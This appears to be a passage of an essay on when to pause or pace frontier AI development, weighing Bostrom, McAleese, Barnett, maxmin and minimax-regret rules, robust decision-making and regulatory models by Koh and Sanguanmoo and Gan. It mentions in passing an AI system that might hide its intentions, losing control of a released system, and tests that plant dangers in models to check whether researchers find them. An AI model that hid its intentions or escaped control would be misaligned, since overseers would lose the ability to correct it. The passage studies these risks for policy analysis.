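
In the example, going now is worth 50. Waiting for full information is worth 90 × d, where d is the share of later value that survives the delay. If d is 0.9, waiting is worth 81. Waiting is worth more than going now as long as d is above about 0.56, meaning the delay destroys less than about 44 per cent of later value.

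Suppose instead that delay reduces the payoff by the usual tenth, but there is also a chance s that development never resumes and the developer ends up with 0. Waiting is then worth (1 − s) × 81, which is more than going now is worth if s is below about 38 per cent.

| Chance of danger | Largest acceptable loss of later value | Largest acceptable chance that development never resumes |
|---|---|---|
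| 3% | 12% | 3% |
| 5% | 21% | 12% |
| 10% | 44% | 38% |
| 20% | No limit | No limit |

Someone who puts the danger at 3 per cent should therefore reject even a short pause if it has a 5 per cent chance of becoming permanent. The limits also fall if the research is less reliable. If the risk is 10 per cent and research would reveal only half of real dangers, waiting remains better until the delay destroys about 29 per cent of later value or the chance of a permanent stop reaches about 21 per cent.

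### The lives that a delay might cost

Bostrom (2026) argues in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delaying superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human abilities, could lead to many deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the choice to that of a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

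He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist, and assumes they have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching at once with a chance x of killing everyone would then give an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 per cent. If a successful launch added only 20 years to each life, the limit would still be 33 per cent.

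These limits compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets the planner wait while safety research reduces the risk, and derives the delay that gives people the most expected years of life:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which research reduces that chance. The yearly rate of death is m₀ = 1/40 before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. A negative result means the planner should launch at once. The formula gives the following delays.

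| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 20% | None | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 90% | 26 years | 15 years | 4.7 years | 1.9 years |

A planner who follows the formula delays launch as long as another year of waiting removes more risk from AI than it adds through ordinary deaths. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the planner would launch when the system still has about a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

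This result assumes that everyone is equally likely to die in any given year, at a rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. But 170,000 deaths a day among roughly 8 billion people is only about 0.8 per cent a year, and most people alive today are young enough to survive a short delay. At the lower rate, the planner should wait until the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, that means a delay of roughly four years instead of none.

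Bostrom also finds that the best delay usually grows if people value distant years less, or would not gamble their remaining life for a chance of a much longer one. It shrinks if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer. Old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people. A treatment for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence could justify a much longer delay, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a treatment is.

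In another version of the model, safety research advances fastest just after the dangerous system has been built, because researchers can then study it. The best policy is often to build the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests with uncertain results, the planner launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. This is the reasoning behind quasi-option value, although the gain from testing is small in his model, which assumes that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

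The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. He writes in *Full speed ahead* that, at 58, he worries an AI apocalypse could kill him before he reaches 65. Under Bostrom's model, he would have more reason than most to want an early launch, because he is older than most people alive. Bostrom acknowledges that people's stated preferences may differ from what his model implies, partly because they disagree about the risk and partly because they care about others.

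### Other catastrophes and future people

A delay also means that humanity faces other dangers for longer without help from advanced AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, tried to compare this added risk with the benefit of more safety research. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point.

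Most of the other figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers together add only about 0.003 per cent of existential risk a year. McAleese concludes that if these were the only other risks, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without adding much danger.

McAleese worries more about new technologies. Engineered pandemics and other risks from future inventions add up to about 8 per cent over the century, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. An aligned superintelligence that arrived first might help humanity survive them. But if that 8 per cent is spread evenly over the century, a year's delay adds less than a tenth of a percentage point of risk, while a year of alignment research removes a full percentage point. On these figures, waiting reduces the total risk until alignment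 research slows considerably. McAleese acknowledges that the figures are guesses, but the two yearly effects differ by more than a factor of ten.

McAleese favours more patience than Bostrom because he counts only catastrophes that would destroy humanity's future, not the deaths that occur every day. The same difference appears in an earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks.

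The best delay in Bostrom's formula depends on what one wants to protect. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive would replace the yearly chance that a person dies with the yearly chance that another catastrophe ends civilisation. McAleese puts that chance at 8 per cent a century, or about 0.08 per cent a year. Suppose that an aligned superintelligence would end those other risks, and that the risk from AI starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The best delay is then about 24 years. With Bostrom's original figures and the same assumptions about how quickly AI becomes safer, it is best to launch at once.

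Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely and future generations counted. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to include this view but left it out to keep the text from getting longer. In what appears to be his reply to a reader's comment, he adds that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct.

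### Pauses that do not end

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a pause could easily last much longer than its supporters intended. He pointed out that scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research fairly quickly, but that the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to a treaty that is still in force. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant.

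Barnett thought an AI pause would probably be extended by default if developers had to prove their systems were safe before resuming. Nobody knows how to prove this, especially if a system might hide its intentions. Computing would also become cheaper during a long pause, so ending it suddenly could bring a large jump in capabilities. That risk would give governments another reason to keep the pause in place.

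Barnett put the chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten extra years, with no fixed end date, at between 10 and 50 per cent. The example's limit of 38 per cent falls within this range, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Barnett was estimating the overall chance of such restrictions and did not assume that they would last forever. If a failed pause lasted ten periods, and each removed a tenth of the remaining payoff, the outcome would still be worth about 31. Waiting would then be the better choice until the chance of such an extension reached about 62 per cent.

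Barnett also argued that a long pause would probably need a world government and intrusive surveillance, because any country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich. This is a serious drawback, but it also makes a permanent pause less likely, because governments may well abandon enforcement that is so difficult and unpopular. Barnett accepted that his argument could be as much about feasibility as about harm, and he was much less sure that a brief pause would be a mistake.

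Bostrom suggests that a pause could also become permanent if each generation of leaders is healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades and so postpones the launch again. He thinks this is least likely when a leading developer pauses alone, because its pause ends when a rival catches up. The danger is greater with a government moratorium and greater still with a tightly enforced international ban. The agreements that best prevent rivals from cheating are therefore the hardest to end. A fixed end date would help, as long as the pause ended automatically unless governments decided to extend it.

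### The industrial revolution and the laws not yet passed

Barnett's other objection is that option reasoning would also justify delaying changes that most people are glad were not delayed. Any large change is hard to reverse, so a rule of delaying such changes until people know more would have required governments to postpone the industrial revolution.

One reply is that people in 1780 could not have learned much about industrial society by waiting, so a delay would have had little quasi-option value. Caution might also have been reasonable at the time, even though things turned out well. The most important reply is that people survived the harms of industrialisation and could correct many of them. Governments limited working hours, banned child labour and cleaned up city air, though often only after decades of suffering. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the harm.

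This reply persuades only people who already think extinction is a real possibility. Barnett found the arguments for an AI catastrophe abstract and poorly supported by evidence from real systems. If he is right, AI is another large change that people can correct as they go, and his comparison is good. Some of the harm from industrialisation, including the carbon dioxide it left in the air, is also proving very hard to undo.

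In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, uses option value to argue against regulation. He describes the power to regulate as a real option. A legislature can pass an AI law now or keep that power until it knows where the problems are, and a law passed too early may address the wrong ones. Rinehart worries mainly about hurried state laws, and he points out that American regulators already have many tools, including consumer protection, product recalls and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

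Rinehart's argument is strong for harms that become visible early and that courts or regulators can then correct, such as biased hiring software. It is weaker for threshold damage, where the disaster itself might be the first evidence that a law is needed. He writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detection is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to act.

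Rinehart and the advocates of pacing want to keep different options open, and they cannot both do so. While a legislature waits, companies continue to build, so waiting has the same effect as going ahead in the example. But a law that makes companies wait uses up part of the legislature's flexibility. Laws that require companies to report incidents or admit outside evaluators avoid much of this conflict because they provide information without stopping development.

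### Which choice is the irreversible one

Both sides can call the other's choice irreversible, so a better test is what people could still do after learning they had chosen wrongly. If a developer releases a dangerous system and loses control of it, new information is of little use. If a government pauses a safe technology, it can lift the pause and recover most of the benefits, unless politics or an enforcement system prevents it. By this test, release is usually harder to reverse than a short pause with a fixed end date, but an international ban with no provision for lifting it could be nearly as hard to reverse as release.

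The answer also depends on whose losses count. A ten-year pause postpones benefits for humanity as a whole, since later generations could still enjoy them, but for a patient who will die within five years it is as irreversible as a catastrophe. People could therefore agree about every probability in the example and still disagree about whether to wait.

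## Decision methods that need no single probability

People who cannot agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe may still agree on a range for it, and several methods need only that range. The maxmin rule and minimax regret each select one action from a list. Robust decision-making is a search for a policy that performs acceptably in most of the futures an analyst can simulate. Two recent economic models describe what an AI regulator can guarantee in the worst case. All of these methods are meant to avoid depending on one disputed figure, such as the 0.1 in the example, though some do so more completely than others.

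### Maxmin and minimax regret

A developer who follows the maxmin rule finds each plan's lowest expected value across the range of probabilities and chooses the plan whose lowest value is highest. Under minimax regret, a plan's regret at a given probability is how far its expected value falls below that of the best plan at that probability, and the developer chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

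In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of axioms follows the maxmin rule. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because if red is less likely than a half in the second urn, black must be more likely. Someone following the maxmin rule considers a range of mixes and judges each bet by the worst of them, so they prefer the first urn for either colour.

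Suppose the developer in the example knows only that the chance of danger lies between 1 and 50 per cent.

| What waiting reveals | Plan | Value at 1% | Value at 50% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Go now | 95 | −150 | 195 |
| The truth | Wait, then decide | 89.1 | 45 | 5.9 |
| The truth | Never go | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Nothing | Go now | 95 | −150 | 150 |
| Nothing | Wait, then go | 85.5 | −135 | 135 |
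| Nothing | Never go | 0 | 0 | 95 |

If waiting reveals the truth, both rules tell the developer to wait. The worst expected value of waiting is 45, and its largest regret is only 5.9, which occurs if the danger is 1 per cent and the developer could have gone ahead at once. If waiting reveals nothing, the developer should never go ahead under either rule. So the developer can't use either rule to decide whether a pause is worthwhile until someone has determined what people would learn from it.

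The two rules also differ in how effective the research must be to justify waiting. Suppose the developer waits, then goes ahead unless the research has found a danger. Under maxmin, this plan is better than staying out only if the research would reveal more than 75 per cent of real dangers. Under minimax regret, about 22 per cent is enough. When the developer knew that the chance of danger was 10 per cent, the research had to reveal only 14 per cent of real dangers to justify waiting.

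The developer may also not know how good the research is. If it cannot rule out that the research would reveal nothing, then under either rule it never goes ahead, because in the worst case for waiting it learns nothing.

Minimising the largest regret can favour a compromise where maxmin does not. If the developer can build any share of the technology, and both benefit and damage are proportional to that share, building about 39 per cent minimises the largest regret, lowering it from 95 to about 58. A maxmin developer would still build nothing, because even a small share has a negative expected value when the chance of danger is 50 per cent.

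### Doubt about the odds and the timing of investment

*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) applies the maxmin rule to the kind of investment that Dixit and Pindyck studied. In the paper, a firm owns a patent and must build a factory to use it. The firm doesn't mind ordinary risk, but it is unsure of the probabilities, so it values each plan using the ones that are worst for that plan. The paper examines whether this uncertainty has the same effect as a wider spread of possible profits.

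Suppose the factory costs 100 and earns 35 in the first period. In the second period it earns 180 in a boom or 40 in a slump, and the interest rate is zero. A firm that waits will build only in a boom.

| What the firm faces | Build now | Wait | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a boom is 50% | 45 | 40 | Build |
| Same chance, but profits of 200 or 20 | 45 | 50 | Wait |
| Chance of a boom is between 40% and 60% | 31 | 32 | Wait |

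A wider spread of profits raises the patent's value from 45 to 50, because a firm that waits can profit from a bigger boom and avoid a deeper slump. Doubt about the odds lowers the patent's value from 45 to 32. Yet both changes lead the firm to wait. Doubt reduces the value of building by 14 and the value of waiting by only 8, since a firm that has waited gets nothing in a slump, however likely the slump is.

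In the full model, profits change continuously. The firm expects them to grow at a rate μ with volatility σ, but it also considers growth rates as low as μ − κσ, where κ measures how much it doubts its own estimate. Nishimura and Ozaki show that a maxmin firm plans for the lowest rate. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, expected growth of 4 per cent, volatility of 20 per cent and κ at 0.1, the firm plans for growth of 2 per cent. For the same current profit, it values a finished factory a quarter lower than a firm with no doubt about its estimate would. It also waits to build until yearly profit reaches about 14.5 per cent of the building cost, while the firm with no doubt waits for 13.6 per cent.

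Miao and Wang (2011), in *Risk, uncertainty, and option exercise*, find that doubt can favour either acting or waiting, depending on which one's results the decision-maker is less sure about. For example, a firm that has a fixed offer for its patent today but no idea what later offers will be may sell at once because it fears the worst about them.

Frontier AI involves both kinds of doubt. A laboratory has a reason to wait if it is mainly unsure whether its next system is safe, but it has a reason to hurry if it is mainly unsure what its rivals will do in the meantime, or whether a pandemic will strike before better medicine exists.

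### Who sets the range

If the developer judges every plan by its worst case, its choice depends heavily on which cases it includes. *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest* makes this point about models like Nishimura and Ozaki's, in which the analyst replaces the firm's estimate with the worst value in the set. In the example, a developer that thinks the chance of danger is probably 2 per cent but might be 50 per cent acts the same as one that thinks it is probably 45 per cent, if both use the same range.

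The next table keeps the bottom of the range at 1 per cent and changes only the top.

| Highest chance of danger considered | Maxmin, if waiting reveals nothing | Minimax regret, if waiting reveals nothing | Either rule, if waiting reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Go now | Go now | Wait |
| 30% | Never go | Delay, then go | Wait |
| 50% | Never go | Never go | Wait |

When waiting reveals the truth, the highest probability a developer takes seriously hardly matters, since both rules favour waiting once it is above about 4 per cent. It matters a great deal when waiting reveals nothing. A maxmin developer then goes ahead if that probability is 19 per cent but never does if it is 21 per cent. It would go ahead if it considered only the AI researchers' survey medians of 5 and 10 per cent. If it also took the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent seriously, it would not go ahead, even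 if every other estimate were close to zero.

The argument about probabilities therefore becomes an argument about which estimates are credible enough to include. This may be easier to settle, because people can agree that a figure is possible without agreeing that it is right. But a single extreme estimate has more influence under these rules than in an average, so each side has a reason to get its own figures included and the other side's excluded.

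The middle row also shows that minimax regret can lead a government to choose a pause that it expects to reveal nothing. If the probability is known and is not exactly 20 per cent, such a delay is never the best plan, because the developer should either go at once or stay out. Yet the delay has the lowest maximum regret here, at 45, because it slightly reduces both the benefit and the damage.

The range of possible losses matters too. Suppose the chance of danger may again be as high as 50 per cent, but the loss could be 40,000 instead of 400. A maxmin developer would then go ahead after waiting only if the research missed fewer than one in 400 real dangers. Developers are unlikely to be able to show that any research programme is that reliable, so anyone who includes very large losses in the worst case has nearly ruled out the technology before the research begins.

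### Testing policies against many futures

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method that relies less on the single worst case. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) starts from the question of which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* explains that ordinary methods require people to agree on a model, values and probabilities before the analysis begins, and often they agree on none of these.

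Analysts who use robust decision-making begin with a few candidate policies. They run each one through a computer model under many combinations of assumptions and record where it does badly. They then look for the conditions the failures share, change the policy to address them, and test it again. Kwakkel's complaint that scenario probabilities are meaningless over long horizons does not apply to this procedure, because the analysts can find out where a policy fails without assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

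To illustrate the procedure on a small scale with the example, suppose the chance of danger is 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and that research during a wait could reveal none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the real dangers. Combining these gives 25 futures. A plan fails in a future if it is worth at least 20 less than the best plan for that future.

| Plan | Futures in which it fails | Conditions for failure |
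|---|---|---|
| Go now | 10 of 25 | Danger is 50%, or it is 10–20% and research is good |
| Wait, then go unless research finds a danger | 3 of 25 | Danger is 50% and research reveals half of dangers or fewer |
| Never go | 19 of 25 | Danger is 10% or less, or it is higher and research is good |

Waiting fails only when the danger is very high and the research is poor, so the developer could add a condition to the plan. Before going ahead, it would test whether its researchers could find dangers deliberately planted in a system, and it would review any incidents during the wait. It would not go ahead if the researchers missed at least half of the planted dangers and the incidents pointed to a very high risk. With this condition, the plan would not fail in any of the 25 futures if both signals were reliable.

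The failure counts depend on which futures the analyst includes, so they are not probabilities. Including more futures with a danger of around 50 per cent would make waiting fail more often, even though the world had not changed. The conditions in the last column are more useful because they are specific enough to debate and watch for.

*Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) recommends policies that adjust in this way. Its example for climate change is a safety valve, which keeps emissions falling but stops the cost from rising too far. An adaptive speed limit on AI would work similarly.

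Water planners have used the method. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, worked with RAND to test its long-term plan against a changing climate. In 2010 Robert Lempert and David Groves reported that the plan could become very expensive under three conditions: much less rain, a larger cut in imported water than the agency expected, and less rain soaking into the ground. They then tested a version in which the agency expanded groundwater storage and water recycling sooner, monitored supply, and invested in efficiency and stormwater capture if a shortage was coming. This version removed more than 80 per cent of the high-cost outcomes they had found.

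That result comes from simulations, so it does not show how much money the agency saved. The analysts had a model of how rain, imports and groundwater produce a water supply, and they could check it against past years. Anyone modeling frontier AI instead has to assume how capability produces danger, and researchers disagree sharply about that. Researchers could run several models, but a policy that did well in all of them might still fail for a reason that none of them included.

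### A fixed fee and a hard limit

A regulator often knows less than the firm it regulates. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a firm that develops a technology, which may be beneficial or harmful, and learns about it privately along the way. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn, how quickly, or whether it can learn anything at all. It sets a schedule of charges in advance and judges each possible schedule by its worst result across all the ways the firm might learn.

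The risk here is that a firm becomes slightly too confident. Suppose society gains 100 from a safe technology and loses 400 from a dangerous one, while the firm gains 100 but pays for only a quarter of the damage. If the chance of danger is 60 per cent, the firm would expect to lose 20 by going ahead, so it does not. Suppose it can first run a study that would detect a real danger half the time. If the study finds no danger, the chance of danger falls to about 43 per cent and the firm goes ahead. Before the study is run, this plan has an expected gain of 10 for the firm but an expected loss of 80 for society.

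The study is accurate within its scope, yet society would be better off without it. A single decision-maker could avoid the harm by ignoring the study, but a regulator cannot when somebody else acts on it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fixed tax combined with a hard quota gives the regulator the best guarantee. The firm pays a fixed fee to take part and can then develop up to a set level at no further charge. It may not exceed that level, whatever it claims to have learned.

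The regulator sets the fee equal to what the firm would expect to gain if it learned nothing. Extra information can only make taking part more attractive, so the regulator can count on the revenue. Below the quota, the firm pays no tax on another step, so it stops only when its own evidence has turned bad. The regulator would want it to stop then too, as with the speed limit. The quota protects society from a firm that is confident enough to continue, but not confident enough for society to share the risk.

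Without a quota, the regulator's losses may have no limit, whether there is no regulation at all or a tax that rises steadily with development. In the worst case, bad news could arrive at any time, and each stretch without any makes the firm just confident enough to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme. Frontier AI might well fit it, since every model that companies release without a catastrophe makes the next one look safer. A tax that rises steeply enough could also limit the losses, but only because it would stop the firm in much the same way as a quota.

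Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a tax with a quota is still the best scheme if the firm chooses what to investigate and the regulator does not know how much that costs, or if the regulator is unsure of the firm's interests. If the regulator also learns, the quota should change with the regulator's evidence, like their later speed limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the scheme to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision and within limits. By 2020, financial regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up such sandboxes, and the European Union's AI Act provides for them too.

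However, the regulator needs a starting probability of harm to set the quota, as it does to set the speed limit. It chooses the level that would be best for itself and the firm together if nobody learned anything. Suppose benefits rise in proportion to development, damage rises with the square of development and reaches 400 at full development, and the firm again bears a quarter of the damage. The quota would then be 80 per cent of full development if the chance of danger were 20 per cent, but 20 per cent if that chance were 50 per cent.

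### Promising safety and speed at once

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan treats a different quantity as unknown, namely how much protection a month of safety research provides. A regulator wants to promise that the hazard of catastrophe will not exceed a ceiling in any month, and also to meet a deadline by which each level of capability must arrive, set 12 months after it would arrive at full speed. The 12 months represent the time a foreign rival would need to catch up. The regulator has to choose a rule before it knows how productive the research will be.

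Most of the numbers again come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, which assumes an 18-month takeoff and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The Project also estimates that outside risk assessors could reduce that chance to about 40 per cent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and works out how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. He calls this level the fitted productivity and measures everything else against it.

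His ceiling is a hazard of about 4.9 per cent a month for the industry, or 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. Without any safety research, just operating the final system would carry a hazard about 57 times as high, so research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. If a laboratory put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, and the whole task would take at least 17.2 months.

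The two promises leave 30 months for the task, the 18 that full-speed development takes plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If research is only *a* times as productive as the fitted value, the task takes at least 17.2/*a* months, which is more than 30 when *a* is below 0.57. No rule can then satisfy both promises, whether it slows, pauses or reorders development. If research might be entirely unproductive, the regulator cannot guarantee any ceiling that the final system would exceed without protection.

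Gan also looks for a rule that works. Under one such rule, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months. It then develops its systems exactly as it would have at full speed, but a year later. Because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, this delayed development takes an eighth of the laboratory's capacity instead of half, and the rest goes to more safety research. This rule keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether any rule would work.

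Customers get no service for the first 30 months, but over five years they lose only 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise have received, because services become much more valuable later. Better evidence about the research would reduce the loss needed to keep the promises. A regulator who knew that productivity was at least the fitted value could let the laboratory learn for 7.5 months and keep serving customers during development, which would reduce the value they receive over five years by 4.1 per cent.

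The first year of this plan is for learning by waiting, which depends on lessons from today's systems still applying to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, the plan would need research to be more productive than the fitted value. Stronger systems might also make research more productive. In one of Gan's variations, half of the knowledge becomes useless and research is three times as productive by the end. The best time to begin a 12-month pause is then about nine months into the takeoff, with a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, but starting at once is almost as good, at 30 per cent.

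Gan's comparison of several pacing rules comes close to robust decision-making. He tests the rules in ten versions of the safety technology, which differ in how quickly research produces results, how much of it carries over to later systems, and whether the danger continues after the takeoff.

| Rule | Worst change in the chance of catastrophe | Best change |
|---|---|---|
| Early 12-month pause, with research capacity moved to safety | −21 points | −68 points |
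| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | −15 points | −71 points |
| AI research may use only an older model | +12 points | −36 points |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | +24 points | −74 points |

A maxmin regulator would choose the early pause. The ceiling does best in a favourable case, but it can make a catastrophe more likely than no regulation would. When research is weak, a laboratory kept under the ceiling spends a long time with systems that are already dangerous. It would fall 25 months behind at half the fitted productivity and 52 months behind at a quarter. The comparison somewhat overstates how well all four rules would perform, because Gan adjusts each one to suit each version of the technology, and a regulator who did not know the version could not do that.

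All these figures rest on one group's judgements, and Gan calls them a scenario, not an estimate. His two limits, 0.57 and 0.69, also depend on the disputed probability more than they appear to. They stay the same if the full-speed risk is 10 per cent instead of 75 only because he tightens the ceiling in proportion. If the regulator kept the original ceiling, the lower limit would fall from 0.57 to about 0.21, so someone who thinks the danger is small has much less reason to doubt that both promises are possible.

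Gan also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule and that outsiders can measure the hazard. Gan models the rival only as the 12-month deadline, so the rival never speeds up, slows down or joins an agreement. If a regulator overestimated its country's lead, it could keep both promises and the rival could still overtake the country.

### What a worst-case rule does to a race

These methods can lead to a completely different decision when there is a rival. Suppose one of the two laboratories knows only that the chance of danger is between 1 and 50 per cent. Waiting would reveal whether the danger is real, but the laboratory has no idea how likely its rival is to overtake it.

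If the developer goes ahead now, its worst expected value is −150. If it waits, its worst expected value is −200, which occurs when the danger is 50 per cent and the rival is certain to go ahead. Under maxmin, a rule that economists designed to describe caution, the developer should therefore go ahead.

Minimax regret gives the opposite answer, which is to wait. The laboratory's largest regret from waiting is 99, if the technology was almost certainly safe and the rival took everything. Its largest regret from going is 195, if the danger was high and the rival would have held back. Two laboratories with the same information and fears could therefore act differently just because they chose different rules, and nobody has shown that any one of these rules is right for a choice like this.

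The maxmin laboratory would wait if it could be sure that the chance of being overtaken was below about 80 per cent. It would not need to trust its rival or estimate what the rival was likely to do. Outside evaluators, or an agreement with even modest enforcement, might provide that assurance long before they could guarantee that nobody would cheat.

Similarly, neither the developer in the example nor Gan's regulator needs to know exactly how well safety research works, but both need good grounds for thinking that it is not almost useless. Laboratories could collect some of this evidence now by planting dangers in existing systems and publishing how many their researchers find. Such tests may miss dangers that nobody planted, but a minimum level of performance that outsiders could check would support a worst-case argument better than another survey of the probability of catastrophe.
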